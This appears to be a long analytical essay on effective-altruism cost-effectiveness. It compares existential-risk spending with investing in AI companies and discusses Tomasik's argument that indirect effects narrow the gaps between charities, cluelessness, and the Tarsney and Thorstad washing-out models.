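Raising companies' financing costs can also backfire. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, find that heavily polluting companies pollute considerably more when their financing costs rise, while clean companies barely change when theirs fall. An AI company short of money might similarly cut safety research before it cut data centres. Its AI would then arrive later but be more dangerous. The evidence on pollution doesn't show that AI companies would behave this way, but it is a reason not to assume that every dollar withheld from them makes the world safer.

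### What a million dollars of new capital does

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into one of the companies building AI data centres. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The four largest spenders invest $740 billion in 2026, the top of their October range.
- A year of this spending produces a year of AI progress, and an extra dollar does as much as an average one.
- The whole million adds to the company's spending, so it doesn't displace another investor's money.
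- Bringing AI forward by a year is worth 10^-10 of the future through timing alone, which is Greenblatt's figure.
- Existential-risk work costs $1 billion per basis point. This is a round number between the middle and high prices for AI safety work.

If $740 billion of AI investment moves AI's arrival by a year, a million dollars moves it by about 43 seconds, which is worth 1.35 × 10^-16 of the future's value. A million dollars of existential-risk work removes a thousandth of a basis point of risk, which is worth 10^-7 of the future's value. The risk work is therefore about 740 million times as valuable.

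The gap is much smaller if faster AI also changes existential risk. Suppose each year of acceleration changes the risk by between 0.01 and 1 percentage point. The upper figure matches McAleese's estimate for a lost year of alignment research, and the lower one assumes that the dangers and benefits of speed nearly cancel out. Speeding AI up by 43 seconds then changes the risk by between 1.35 × 10^-10 and 1.35 × 10^-8. The effect of the risk work is 740 times as large as the lower figure and 7.4 times as large as the upper one.

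The investment may well do harm, though, in which case these ratios show how much risk work it would take to offset that harm. For the $1 million investment, this would cost $1,350 at 0.01 points per year, $135,000 at 1 point, and $4.7 million at the 35 points implied by Gan's scenario.

In symbols, investing D dollars has a share of the future of

(x × β × D / S) × (1/T − k).

Here S is a year's total spending, x is the fraction of the investment that becomes extra spending, and β is the effect of an extra dollar relative to an average one. The second bracket is the earlier formula for a year's acceleration, which subtracts the added risk from the timing effect. The example sets both x and β to one.

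The table changes one assumption at a time. Each entry is the effect of $1 million of risk work divided by the effect of $1 million invested in AI, ignoring whether the investment does good or harm. The last two columns assume that each year of acceleration changes risk by 0.01 or 1 percentage point.

| Assumption changed | Timing effect only | Risk changes by 0.01 points | Risk changes by 1 point |
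|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 million | 740 | 7.4 |
| Risk work costs $7 million per basis point | 110 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Risk work costs $200 million per basis point | 3.7 billion | 3,700 | 37 |
| Risk work costs $10 billion per basis point | 74 million | 74 | 0.74 |
| 24% of a share purchase reaches the company | 3.1 billion | 3,100 | 31 |
| 1% of a share purchase reaches the company | 74 billion | 74,000 | 740 |
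| An extra dollar does half as much as an average one | 1.5 billion | 1,500 | 15 |
| $100 billion of research spending sets the pace | 100 million | 100 | 1 |
| A year is worth 10^-9 of the future through timing | 74 million | 740 | 7.4 |

The one-half and $100 billion figures are invented. The others come from evidence on share purchases and from earlier estimates of the cost of existential-risk work and how long the future will last.

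The million dollars brings AI's arrival forward by at most 43 seconds if it goes into the same mix of spending as the other $740 billion. As with safety work, an extra dollar probably achieves less than the average dollar. The $740 billion also leaves out other companies that contribute to AI progress. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, and adding this to the total reduces the 43 seconds to 38. When chips or buildings are scarce, more money may just raise their price.

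Data centres also serve today's customers, which does little to bring more advanced AI forward. A company that spends its new capital mainly on research could therefore make more progress per dollar. If $100 billion of annual research spending determines the pace of progress, an extra million dollars brings advanced AI forward by over five minutes. If each year of earlier arrival changes risk by one percentage point, that million dollars affects risk as much as a million dollars of risk work does.

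The ratio could change greatly if several assumptions are wrong at once. It is about 10 million with the cheapest risk work, the smallest change in risk and a share purchase that passes on only 1 percent. It falls to 0.1 with the most expensive risk work, the larger change in risk and a $100 billion research budget. One to three orders of magnitude is therefore a fair central estimate of the gap, but the true gap could fall outside that range.

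Some of these combinations are hard to reconcile. At $1 billion per basis point, removing McAleese's one percentage point of risk would cost $100 billion, almost a thousand times what the world spent on AI safety in 2024. Someone who believes both numbers must think that most of the benefit of an extra year comes from something money can't buy, such as time for researchers to learn from one another. Otherwise, if speeding up AI does great harm, safety work must be cheap. At $1 million per basis point, the ratio in the last column would be 7,400 instead of 7.4.

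### Giving the profits to AI safety

Someone who expects AI companies to prosper can buy their shares and donate the gains. If faster AI is harmful, buying the shares does harm before the donations do any good. Only the profit beyond what other investments would have earned should count as a benefit, since the investor could have donated those gains instead.

The next table gives the extra profit, as a percentage of the original stake, that would have to go to risk work to cancel the harm. It uses the same $740 billion of spending and $1 billion per basis point.

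| Where the money goes | Each year of speed adds 0.01 points of risk | 1 point | 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capital for the company | 0.14% | 14% | 470% |
| Existing shares, 24% reaches the company | 0.03% | 3.2% | 110% |
| Existing shares, 1% reaches the company | 0.001% | 0.14% | 4.7% |

When an investor buys existing shares, the extra profit needed can be quite small unless faster AI development is as dangerous as in Gan's scenario. The profit needed doubles if a donated dollar will buy half as much risk reduction by the time the investor sells. No profit is large enough if it arrives after safety work has stopped making a difference.

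An employee of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has defended buying Nvidia shares with a similar calculation. It supposes that the AI build-out will cost $2 trillion over a couple of years without a pause and $1 trillion with one, so a pause removes $1 trillion. (The employee describes this as Nvidia's own spending, though Nvidia mainly sells chips to the companies that pay for the data centres.) If AI looks unacceptably dangerous, METR has at least a 2.5 percent chance of contributing substantially to a pause, and its contribution would be 10 percent. METR's work therefore reduces the expected build-out by

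0.025 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $2.5 billion.

If another $50 million achieved the same again, each donated dollar would remove $50 of spending on the build-out.

If someone buys $5 billion of Nvidia shares and half of that money reaches the build-out, the purchase adds $2.5 billion to it. A donation of $50 million, or 1 percent of the investment, would cancel the effect. Investing and donating therefore leaves the investor with more money if Nvidia beats the alternative investment by more than 1 percent. Nvidia had beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 500 percent over the previous five years. The employee concluded that this was more than 100 times the margin the strategy needed.

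Two comparisons make the ratio of 50 to 1 more plausible. If a year of progress costs $740 billion and adds one percentage point of risk, removing a basis point of risk means cutting the build-out by $7.4 billion. At 50 to 1, that takes $148 million in donations, close to the middle price of $200 million for the same reduction through AI safety work. The employee puts METR's budget at a few million dollars. The $50 million is many times that, which leaves some room for diminishing returns.

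The investment return is a weaker part of the argument, because Nvidia's past gains are poor evidence of its future ones. If the market already expects AI companies to do well, their shares offer no extra return on average except as compensation for greater risk. The chance that METR helps to bring about a pause is also a guess. If each donated dollar removed only 50 cents of build-out instead of $50, the shares would have to beat the alternative by 100 percent. Even at that rate, they would need to beat it by only 2 percent if just 1 percent of the purchase reached the build-out.

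A critic objected that AI companies could use the money to lobby against a pause, perhaps getting $20 of extra build-out per dollar spent. The employee replied that Nvidia would already have taken its best lobbying opportunities, so another dollar would achieve far less. METR also publishes measurements that companies would find hard to dispute. The critic agreed that investing and donating could make sense for people confident in their choice of charity, but lacked that confidence and didn't want to contribute to the build-out.

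Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, follows this strategy with much larger sums. His stated policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Anthropic would probably have found venture capital without him, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He also gives more when he is wealthier, and his AI investments are likely to do well if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety projects most need the money.

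Another critic thought Anthropic would have struggled to get started if Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, hadn't invested. Tallinn replied that it would have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but conceded that investors known for their interest in safety may have helped it recruit its first staff. If Tallinn is right about the money, x in the formula is close to zero for that investment. The investment could still have sped up AI by helping Anthropic recruit, but the formula doesn't include that effect.

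Tallinn's giving is large enough to matter in the worked example. The grants listed by one fund Tallinn supports grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn says about half of the total isn't listed there. At $1 billion per basis point and one percentage point of risk per year, $41 million of good grants would offset the harm from about $300 million of new capital. At $200 million per basis point, the same grants would offset the harm from $1.5 billion.

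How much donors lose by avoiding AI shares depends on how far those shares can still rise. In an older argument, AI companies make up 5 percent of a stock index. If transformative AI raised that to 50 percent, AI shares would grow ten times as much as the index, and someone holding the whole index would miss 90 percent of the possible gains. More recently, an investor counted frontier AI developers and their suppliers as nearly 30 percent of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. If that rose to 50 percent, these companies would beat the index by a factor of only 1.7. That would still meet most of the requirements in the table, but it is a much weaker reason to hold AI shares than a factor of ten.

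### Conflicts of interest, signals and falling shares

A donor with a large stake in AI companies loses money if governments halt AI development. Critics of AI investing worry that such donors will find reasons to oppose a pause, or will keep putting off selling and giving in the hope that their shares rise further. Putting the shares into a charitable fund removes the personal gain, but the donor may still want them to rise so that there is more to give away.

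This bias could easily do more harm than the investment. In the METR employee's example, a pause removes $1 trillion of spending, so if conflicted donors made a pause a quarter of a percentage point less likely, they would add $2.5 billion to the expected build-out. Buying $5 billion of Nvidia shares adds the same amount in that calculation.

An investment can also look like an endorsement. Tallinn had this worry before investing in Anthropic, and acknowledged that another potential backer had stayed out largely because of it. The critic of the investment added that shareholders may find it harder to criticise the company later, and suggested that investors publish their concerns before they invest, so that engineers considering a job there would know what to watch for.

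Some people expect a company to raise less from other investors when one investor puts money in, while others expect it to raise more. The answer probably depends on the company. Alphabet had more buyers than it needed, so one of them could hardly have attracted the rest. In a start-up's first funding round, a respected investor could do more to attract others.

Owning shares offers some influence. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that people who want to change a company buy its shares and vote, since those who sell will probably hand their votes to someone who cares less. But some shares carry no votes. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had put $500 million into Anthropic, far more than any other early backer, in exchange for non-voting shares.

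AI shares can also lose value before donors give the money away. Nvidia's price fell by about 60 percent in 2022. After the third-quarter results of 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet lost a combined market value of nearly $900 billion, Finance.ua reports. Alphabet's shares fell by 13 percent and Amazon's by 7 percent. The Standard reports that the cost of insuring against default had reached record levels for Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia and Meta. Owners of shares in private companies, such as start-ups, also can't always sell when they want to, which Tallinn has named as one limit on the size of the grants.

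Many donors to AI safety hold the same kinds of investment, so a crash could force them all to cut their grants at once. The organisations they fund might then have to dismiss staff just as the public came to see warnings about AI as part of the hype. The lost grants would matter less if the crash also made capital scarce and slowed AI down, as is usually argued, but that depends on why the shares fall. In the autumn of 2026 investors were worried about the cost of the build-out and how soon it would pay off, but the four largest spenders still planned to invest at least $720 billion that year. Donors who held shares in those companies had less to give, with little sign that AI was slowing down.

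## How indirect effects narrow the gaps between interventions

Counting even a small effect of AI investment on existential risk, as well as its effect on timing, cut the gap between risk work and AI investment from a factor of 740 million to 740. Tomasik argues that indirect effects narrow most gaps between charities in a similar way. With these effects included, he expects few charities to differ in expected cost-effectiveness by more than tens to hundreds of times.

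Tomasik suspects that one more dollar given to many charities has effects that differ in size by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than 5 or 10 times within a single field, though some of the effects may be harmful. His claim covers charities that most people would consider potentially important, roughly the better half of those registered in America. He allows for exceptions, such as a charity that secretly burned its donations. He offers five arguments, which he calls weak, and doesn't claim that any of them covers every case.

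### Several effects at once

Every charity has several effects, and a charity that is ten times better than another in one respect is rarely ten times better in all of them. Tomasik illustrates this by comparing the value per dollar of two imaginary charities.

| Effect | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 1,000 | 1 |
| Second effect | 10 | 0.5 |
| Third effect | 40 | 6.5 |
| Fourth effect | −20 | −1 |
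| Total | 1,030 | 7 |

Charity A is 1,000 times as good as charity B on the main effect, but only 1,030 / 7, or about 147 times, as good overall. Nearly all of the change comes from B, whose side effects raise its total from 1 to 7, while A's add only 3 percent. The gap would have widened if B's harmful effect were −7.5 instead of −1, because B's total would then be 0.5 and A would be 2,060 times as good.

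In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik applies this reasoning to research on dung beetles, which Bostrom had used as an example of unimportant work. Such research also trains young scientists and improves statistical methods that other fields use. Tomasik would rather have 1,000 papers on future suffering and 1,000 on dung beetles than 1,001 on future suffering and none on dung beetles, which implies that one paper on future suffering is worth less than 1,000 on dung beetles.

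### Donations that others would have made

An outstanding charity can often find money elsewhere. If other donors would have covered 90 percent of a funding gap, filling it achieves a tenth of what it seems to, plus whatever those donors do with the money they save. Childhood vaccination, for example, was among the most cost-effective interventions in a large comparison of health programmes, but the Gates Foundation and international aid agencies already fund nearly all of it, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023).

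A small field can also look more promising than it is. In 2014 Tomasik guessed that technical work on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year, and expected it to become a recognised part of computer science. By late 2017 he thought this had largely happened. When a field is about to grow, early work may add little to what later researchers would have done anyway. But Tomasik concedes that early work may also be what brings in the later funding.

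This argument is weaker where donors want different things. Someone attached to an art gallery won't move their money to peace research merely because it would do more good there, so a large gap between the two can last.

### People who move between causes

Some of the people who join one cause later move to another. Suppose a share s of those who join cause W end up in cause X, and let w and x be the value of a person's work in each. Bringing one person into W is then worth

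(1 − s)w + sx.

If w is zero or more, this is at least sx, so bringing a person into X is at most 1/s times as valuable as bringing one into W. In Tomasik's example, 5 percent of people move, which limits the ratio to 20. If only 0.1 percent move, the limit is 1,000. The limit holds even if the work in W is useless, and however large the future is.

In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Alex HT wrote that some people join effective altruism to work on poverty or animal welfare and later turn to long-run causes. The record of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, also helps introduce newcomers to the movement. Alex HT thought that work on near-term causes might be good only because of such effects on the long-term future.

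People also move in the other direction. If bringing a person into W draws a share t of a person away from X, and W's own work is worth very little, the ratio is about 1 / |s − t|. With s at 5 percent and t at 4.9 percent, the ratio is 1,000. The two flows would have to match almost perfectly for the ratio to reach 10^30, but it exceeds 1,000 whenever they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and nobody has measured them well enough to rule that out. The argument is therefore much stronger against astronomical ratios than against ratios of a few thousand.

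This limit is for people, but donors give money. Tomasik connects the two with the case of Homeopaths Without Borders, which some might consider a textbook example of a charity with no effect. Suppose it spends a fraction f of its budget on fundraising, and this brings in the whole budget again. Each dollar of fundraising then raises 1/f dollars. A donation of D dollars puts fD into fundraising, which raises

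fD × (1/f) = D.

If 5 percent of that money would otherwise have gone to charities like Oxfam, the harm the donation does by diverting it equals 5 percent of the good that giving D dollars to Oxfam would do. The harm is smaller if extra fundraising raises less than average.

The same reasoning applies to AI investment. If a year of acceleration adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, $1,350 of existential-risk work offsets the harm from $1 million of new capital. The harm and the benefit would therefore cancel if 0.135 percent of the investment eventually reached such work, for example through donations by the company's staff. That share is small enough that near-exact cancellation is plausible.

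### Ideas and decisions that other people share

A charity may seem exceptional because it promotes an important new idea. Tomasik suggests asking why nobody has proposed the idea before, since it may have a flaw that its supporters haven't noticed. If the idea is sound, it was probably one of the easier ones to think of, because people have easy ideas much more often than hard ones. Somebody else would have thought of it later, so supporting it only brings it forward. Tomasik makes an exception for people with a record of major discoveries, such as Einstein.

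His remaining argument is more speculative. People who reason alike tend to make similar choices, so one person's decision may have logical implications for what others decide, including people in the distant future. Tomasik imagines a project that influences how advanced AI develops and thereby reduces expected future suffering by 10^-20 percent. Helping people today has a negligible direct effect on the future. But if it implied a slightly different decision by each of 10^40 future people, it might reduce total suffering by 10^-19 percent, ten times as much. Tomasik calls the example unrealistic and says the implications could equally be bad. Until someone can work them out, they add uncertainty to both options and give no reason to prefer either.

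### How much measured programmes differ

Global health has some of the best data for checking Tomasik's range. A 2006 World Bank report estimated how many years of healthy life 107 interventions saved per dollar. According to 80,000 Hours, the best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. The top 2.5 percent were about 50 times as good as the median but only 11 times as good as the mean. The mean is the right comparison for a donor who would otherwise choose at random. The worst intervention is a poor baseline because the ratio grows without limit as that intervention's effectiveness approaches zero.

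In the larger datasets that 80,000 Hours examined, which also cover education, climate change and American social policy, the top 2.5 percent of programmes were usually 8 to 20 times as good as the mean. Programmes at the top of such lists tend to be there partly because their estimates are too high. Bednets, for example, were estimated to save 90 years of healthy life per $1,000 in the 2006 data, but GiveWell's 2022 estimates imply about 6. 80,000 Hours therefore guesses that the best measurable programmes in a cause are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. If programmes whose effects nobody can measure in advance are included, the best might be 10 times as good as the mean, or perhaps 100. It thinks whole problem areas often differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

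These figures are close to Tomasik's range for programmes within a field and reach or exceed the top of it for programmes in different fields. But they mostly include only each programme's intended outcome. 80,000 Hours notes that large positive side effects could narrow the gaps further, while large negative ones could reverse the ranking.

### Small changes to the world's trajectory

Ordinary activities can affect the long-run future without feeding into existential-risk work. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished three benefits of a good action. Curing a child's blindness, for example, helps the child, may speed up development a little, and may change the world's long-run trajectory. Preventing extinction would be an extreme change of trajectory, but much smaller changes to values, laws or institutions could also matter. Edison's light bulb sped up development, since someone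 else would have invented it later. The American Constitution is a likelier example of a trajectory change, because it could easily have been a different document and is now hard to change.

Beckstead accepted that preventing extinction would be far better than making the future a millionth better, but pointed out that the larger problem isn't always the better use of money. A millionth of the future's value equals about a hundredth of a basis point of existential risk, which costs $2 million to remove at the middle price for AI safety. Beckstead thought that better education, science or politics could produce many such small improvements, though it would be hard to predict which ones. In a talk summarised in Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he concluded that much of what people do without thinking about the far future may still be valuable for it. He added that projects aimed at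 specific long-run problems might have much larger returns.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula for counting both kinds of effect. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, its total effect is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the value of the change in existential risk, and the second is the value of making a surviving civilisation better or worse.

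The paper's main example is a strong world government that would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. The government would also be more authoritarian and allow less diversity, which would make the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasted. If a future without catastrophe is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 (0.01 × 100) and the loss of value subtracts 5, so the world government makes the future worse by 4. But it would be the right choice under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

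Maxipok would be a safe guide if the future's value were close to all or nothing. One argument that it is says any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach a near-ideal state. The paper replies that an immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is good and not care. Another argument is that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than almost all the others. The paper takes no position on this, but notes that different groups may divide up space. The future could then have almost any value, depending on how much space goes to groups that use it well, and slightly increasing their share would make the future slightly better.

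If these arguments are right, many more activities could have a measurable share of the future, but the shares may not be large. At the middle price, $1 million of AI safety work has a share of 5 × 10^-7, so $1 million of ordinary spending would need a share of at least 5 × 10^-10 to be within a factor of 1,000. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, which is 100 million times as much. If all of it had that average effect in the same direction, each year of economic activity would change the future's value by about 5 percent. This is conceivable if humanity's long-run course will be settled soon. To be within a factor of 100, the yearly change would have to be about 50 percent, which is very hard to believe.

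At the high price for safety work, a factor of 100 requires a change of only 1 percent a year, so Tomasik's range is easier to accept for someone who thinks safety work is expensive. The individual effects could also be larger if many of them cancelled each other out, and good charities may do more than average spending.

Eight years after publishing the essay, Tomasik still thought it basically correct, but said that it was more plausible if many parts of society would shape the future. He would expect somewhat larger differences between charities if a small group of people who weren't already very well known were going to have dramatically more influence than others, and donors could identify them in advance.

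### When effects multiply

Adding a similar amount to two unequal numbers brings their ratio closer to one, but multiplying both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude*, a 2014 post on the blog Philosophy for Programmers, makes this objection. Some of a charity's strengths do multiply. Better logistics, for example, makes everything else it does more effective. In the post's simulation of charities with ten qualities, each scored at random from 0 to 10, the totals clustered around 50 when the scores were added, but the results differed by many orders of magnitude when the scores were multiplied.

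The blogger then wrote a charity's impact as I = D × F, where D is its direct effect and F its indirect effects. If D and F are independent, the expected impact is the expected value of D times the expected value of F. Two charities that have the same expected F but differ 1,000-fold in D then also differ 1,000-fold in expected impact.

Tomasik agreed that a charity's abilities can multiply, but expected the ablest charities to have attracted other donors already. He argued that effects on the world mostly add up, because each charity changes the world so little. Suppose the value of the future is peace P times philosophical progress Q, and a charity raises them by small amounts p and q. The gain is

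(P + p)(Q + q) − PQ = pQ + qP + pq.

If p is a millionth of P and q is a millionth of Q, the first two terms are each a millionth of the total and the last is a trillionth, so the gain is almost exactly the sum of two separate effects.

The blogger replied that many indirect effects are proportional to the direct effect. Handing out twice as many bednets, for instance, should add twice as many years of schooling. Tomasik answered that other effects, such as staff training, publicity and donors moving between charities, don't differ 1,000-fold among international health charities.

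Both claims can be right about different indirect effects. Suppose two charities have direct effects of 1,000 and 1, and extra schooling raises each by 50%. The totals are 1,500 and 1.5, and the ratio is still 1,000. If training and publicity then add 5 to each, the totals are 1,505 and 6.5, and the ratio falls to about 230. How far the gap narrows depends on how much of the weaker charity's effect is unrelated to its intended work.

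Multiplying many random factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which has a few very large values, and the measured results are consistent with this. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* examined 93 health interventions and found that a lognormal distribution fitted them well, as did a power law. In the upper tail of the fitted power law, interventions ten times as effective are about 13 times as rare. But errors in the estimates exaggerate the spread. If the estimates are typically off by 100 percent, interventions ten times as effective would really be about 63 times as rare. The data also cover only direct health benefits, so they can't show whether indirect effects multiply or add.

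### When nobody can estimate the indirect effects

Calculating the ratio between two activities' values requires an estimate of each, but people may have no sensible estimate of an activity's long-run effects. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) separates simple cases from complex ones. Delaying a stranger for a moment is a simple case. It might change which children are later born, but there is no more reason to expect a tyrant than a benefactor, so Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. In complex cases, people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects but can't tell which are stronger. Greaves argues that they can't assume these effects cancel, and that the problem is especially pressing for effective altruism.

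Tomasik gives an example of the complex kind in an imagined conversation with his younger self about safer seat belts. Seat belts save lives, but each person saved eats more than a thousand chickens over a lifetime. Safer cars may also lead to more driving and more car parks, which leave less room for wild animals. Tomasik counts having fewer wild animals as good, because he thinks many of them have short lives and painful deaths. But more driving also worsens climate change, which could make the world less stable. The younger Tomasik changes his mind about seat belts with each new consideration. He can't stop at some point and assume the remaining effects cancel out, because his answer depends on where he stops.

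Suppose reasonable estimates of a bednet donation's share of the future run from −10^-9 to 10^-9, while those for an equal donation to AI safety run from 10^-8 to 10^-6. No single ratio describes the gap, because the bednet share might be zero, but AI safety is better on every estimate. If the AI safety share might also be as low as −10^-7, because the work could backfire, neither donation is better on every estimate.

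The philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers this kind of case in *Maximal Cluelessness*. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Mogensen argues that many of effective altruism's rankings of causes are hard to reconcile with this rule because indirect effects are so important and obscure. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) goes further, rejecting Greaves's distinction and concluding that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If these philosophers are right, indirect effects make both modest and astronomical ratios unjustified, so they don't establish that the gaps are modest.

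Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay suggests a partial solution, which is to look at how earlier discoveries changed an estimate. In its example, a boy called Andrew starts with a mildly negative view of giving blood, then learns of five considerations that he scores at 3, −5, −2, 10 and −1. Their average is 1, with a standard error of 2.6, so he can infer almost nothing about whether the next one will be positive. With 100 considerations and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.6. But Tomasik acknowledges that past experience is a poor guide if later discoveries are larger than earlier ones or overturn several at once, as they may be.

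### Small ratios with opposite signs

Even when the ratio between two interventions is small, one may do good and the other harm. Tomasik says his argument does not cover whether a charity's overall effect is good, and he expects a random charity to do more harm than good in many cases. Harm is also fairly common in ordinary policy. Of about 370 American social programmes in one database that 80,000 Hours examined, 19 percent made people worse off.

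Gina, a reader of the Philosophy for Programmers post, gave the example of two charities with values of −5 and 400. Few people would call them similar, even though the ratio between them is only 80 in size. Moving a dollar from the first to the second gains 405 units of value, which is more than the second charity produces.

In discussing a local farm sanctuary with Gina, Tomasik supposed that one in 25 of the people it approached would later support a national group, which was at most ten times less cost-effective than the leafleting charity Vegan Outreach. Counting only this effect, Vegan Outreach would be no more than 250 times as cost-effective as the sanctuary. Gina objected that without the sanctuary, most of these people might have found a more effective charity. Tomasik agreed that the sanctuary's effect could be negative, and that only a closer look at where people came from and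 where they went next could show whether it was.

Ratios also depend on what counts as zero. Tomasik measures every use of money against burning it, which slightly raises the value of everyone else's money. Suppose two charities are worth 101 and 1 on this scale. If zero were set at something 10 units worse than burning the money, they would be worth 111 and 11, and the ratio would fall from 101 to about 10. A donor would still gain 100 units by choosing the better charity.

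### Estimates now and after long study

Tomasik uses "expected value" to mean the estimate someone would reach after studying a charity for many years. A newcomer might reasonably estimate zero for lack of information, but an expert would almost certainly find some effect. If a charity has N independent side effects, each equally likely to be good or bad and with a typical size of σ, their total has a typical size of σ√N. With 25 such effects, the total is typically about five times as large as a single effect.

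This narrowing matters less than it seems to for someone who has to give today. Suppose charity X has an expected value of zero and charity Y one of 1,000. Years of study might show that X is really worth either 10 or −10, and Y's effect would then be 100 times the size of X's. But if those two results are equally likely, a donation to X today still has an expected value of zero. Tomasik accepts that a donor who can't wait should prefer Y "to an infinite degree". The ratio is likely to shrink as people learn more, but they can't use the smaller ratio until they know whether X does good or harm.

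This is a considerable concession, because much of Tomasik's case against astronomical differences is a prediction about the size of effects people would discover later, while a donor has to use the estimates available now. If the donor has some reason to think X does a little good, their current estimate of its value isn't zero, and the ratio may be modest today. If the good and bad effects seem evenly balanced, the ratio can still be enormous.

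## What the ratios become if long-run effects fade

Preventing a catastrophe this century does little for the far future if humanity dies out in the next century anyway. More generally, an action's effects may fade until they make no predictable difference to the far future, which longtermists call washing out. Existential-risk work would then do less good than one would estimate from its price per basis point. But the effects of faster AI progress may fade too, so the ratio between the two could rise, fall or stay the same.

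### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares two uses of $1 million. Given as cash to people in extreme poverty, it produces about 3,000 years of healthy life. Spent on existential-risk work, it raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now by a small amount, p. The model excludes anything the risk work achieves before then.

After the first thousand years, events that make the original spending irrelevant occur at an average rate of r per year. For example, a war or a pathogen might destroy the civilisation that the spending saved. Or, if humanity died out despite the spending, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. The probability that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

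If humanity stays on Earth and produces a steady value of v per year, the expected benefit of the risk work over all later years is

p × ∫ v e^(−rt) dt = pv / r.

To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise the probability by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^-14. If v is six billion years of healthy life per year, roughly today's level, the risk work beats the cash only when r is below 4 × 10^-8, or fewer than one disruption every 25 million years. Tarsney thinks new intelligent species could evolve on Earth more often than that.

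The result is very different if humanity settles other stars. If it expands at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time. While humanity is spreading through the Milky Way, the benefit of existential-risk work is proportional to 1/r^4, so halving r, the annual rate of disruption, makes the work 16 times as valuable. Existential-risk work then ranks first when r is below 0.000182, or fewer than one disruption every 5,500 years.

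| Disruptions per year | Risk work compared with cash, Earth only | Risk work compared with cash, other stars settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 0.004 | 110,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.04 | 160 million |

Tarsney chose a very low p to make the case for longtermism harder. Even at the high price for AI safety work, $10 billion per basis point, a million dollars lowers existential risk by 10^-8, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. If humanity stayed on Earth and faced a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, only about 13 percent of that reduction would still count after a thousand years. The benefits of the risk work after that point would still roughly match those of the cash transfers.

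Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty favours long-run work, because small chances of a very stable future raise the average so much. Suppose someone gives a 0.1 percent chance to space settlement, a 0.1 percent chance to a disruption rate of one in a million or less, a 1 percent chance to expansion at 80 percent of the speed of light, and a one-in-a-million chance to stars surrounded by digital minds. The risk work is then at least 14 billion times as good as the cash, even with the original p.

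Tarsney is uneasy about this because the advantage may depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10^-18 or less, and many people doubt that such tiny probabilities should guide decisions. The worry is weaker if p is around 10^-7, which is what $1 million achieves at $1 billion per basis point. If a stable, star-settling future is also more likely than not, the relevant probability could be 10^-8 or more.

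### The same risk every century

Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, reaches a more damaging result with a simpler model. Humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century, and each century it survives has the same value v. The value of surviving this century, including everything that may follow, is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. The benefit is therefore

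fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value, whether the risk is 20 percent or 1 percent, and eliminating it is worth one century. A higher risk means there is more to prevent but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. If each century is better than the last, with values of v, 2v, 3v and so on, the benefit of removing a fraction f of this century's risk is fv/r, where r is the risk per century. At a 20 percent risk, that is still at most five times the value of the present century.

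Thorstad concludes that longtermists weaken their case when they argue that existential risk is very high, unless they also show that the risk will fall. Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and delay, for instance, assumed a future of billions of years. Humanity would need to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years.

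Allowing for later risks can greatly raise a published cost estimate. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworks the pandemic study from which Greaves and MacAskill took their healthcare figures. By one of the study's methods, spending $250 billion would save years of life at a cost of $31 to $1,600 each. If total extinction risk is 20 percent in every century, the cost rises to $12,500 to $625,000, because something else would probably soon end the future that the spending protects. If we also assume that the spending lowers pandemic risk only in this century, the cost is $60,000 to $3.1 million. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

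The comparison with AI investment depends largely on whether the investment changes existential risk. Constant risk makes the whole future less valuable, but removing a basis point of risk this century is still worth about 0.0001 of the value that remains. If AI investment affects the future mainly by changing existential risk, constant risk reduces the value of both sides by the same proportion, and the earlier ratios of 740 and 7.4 still hold.

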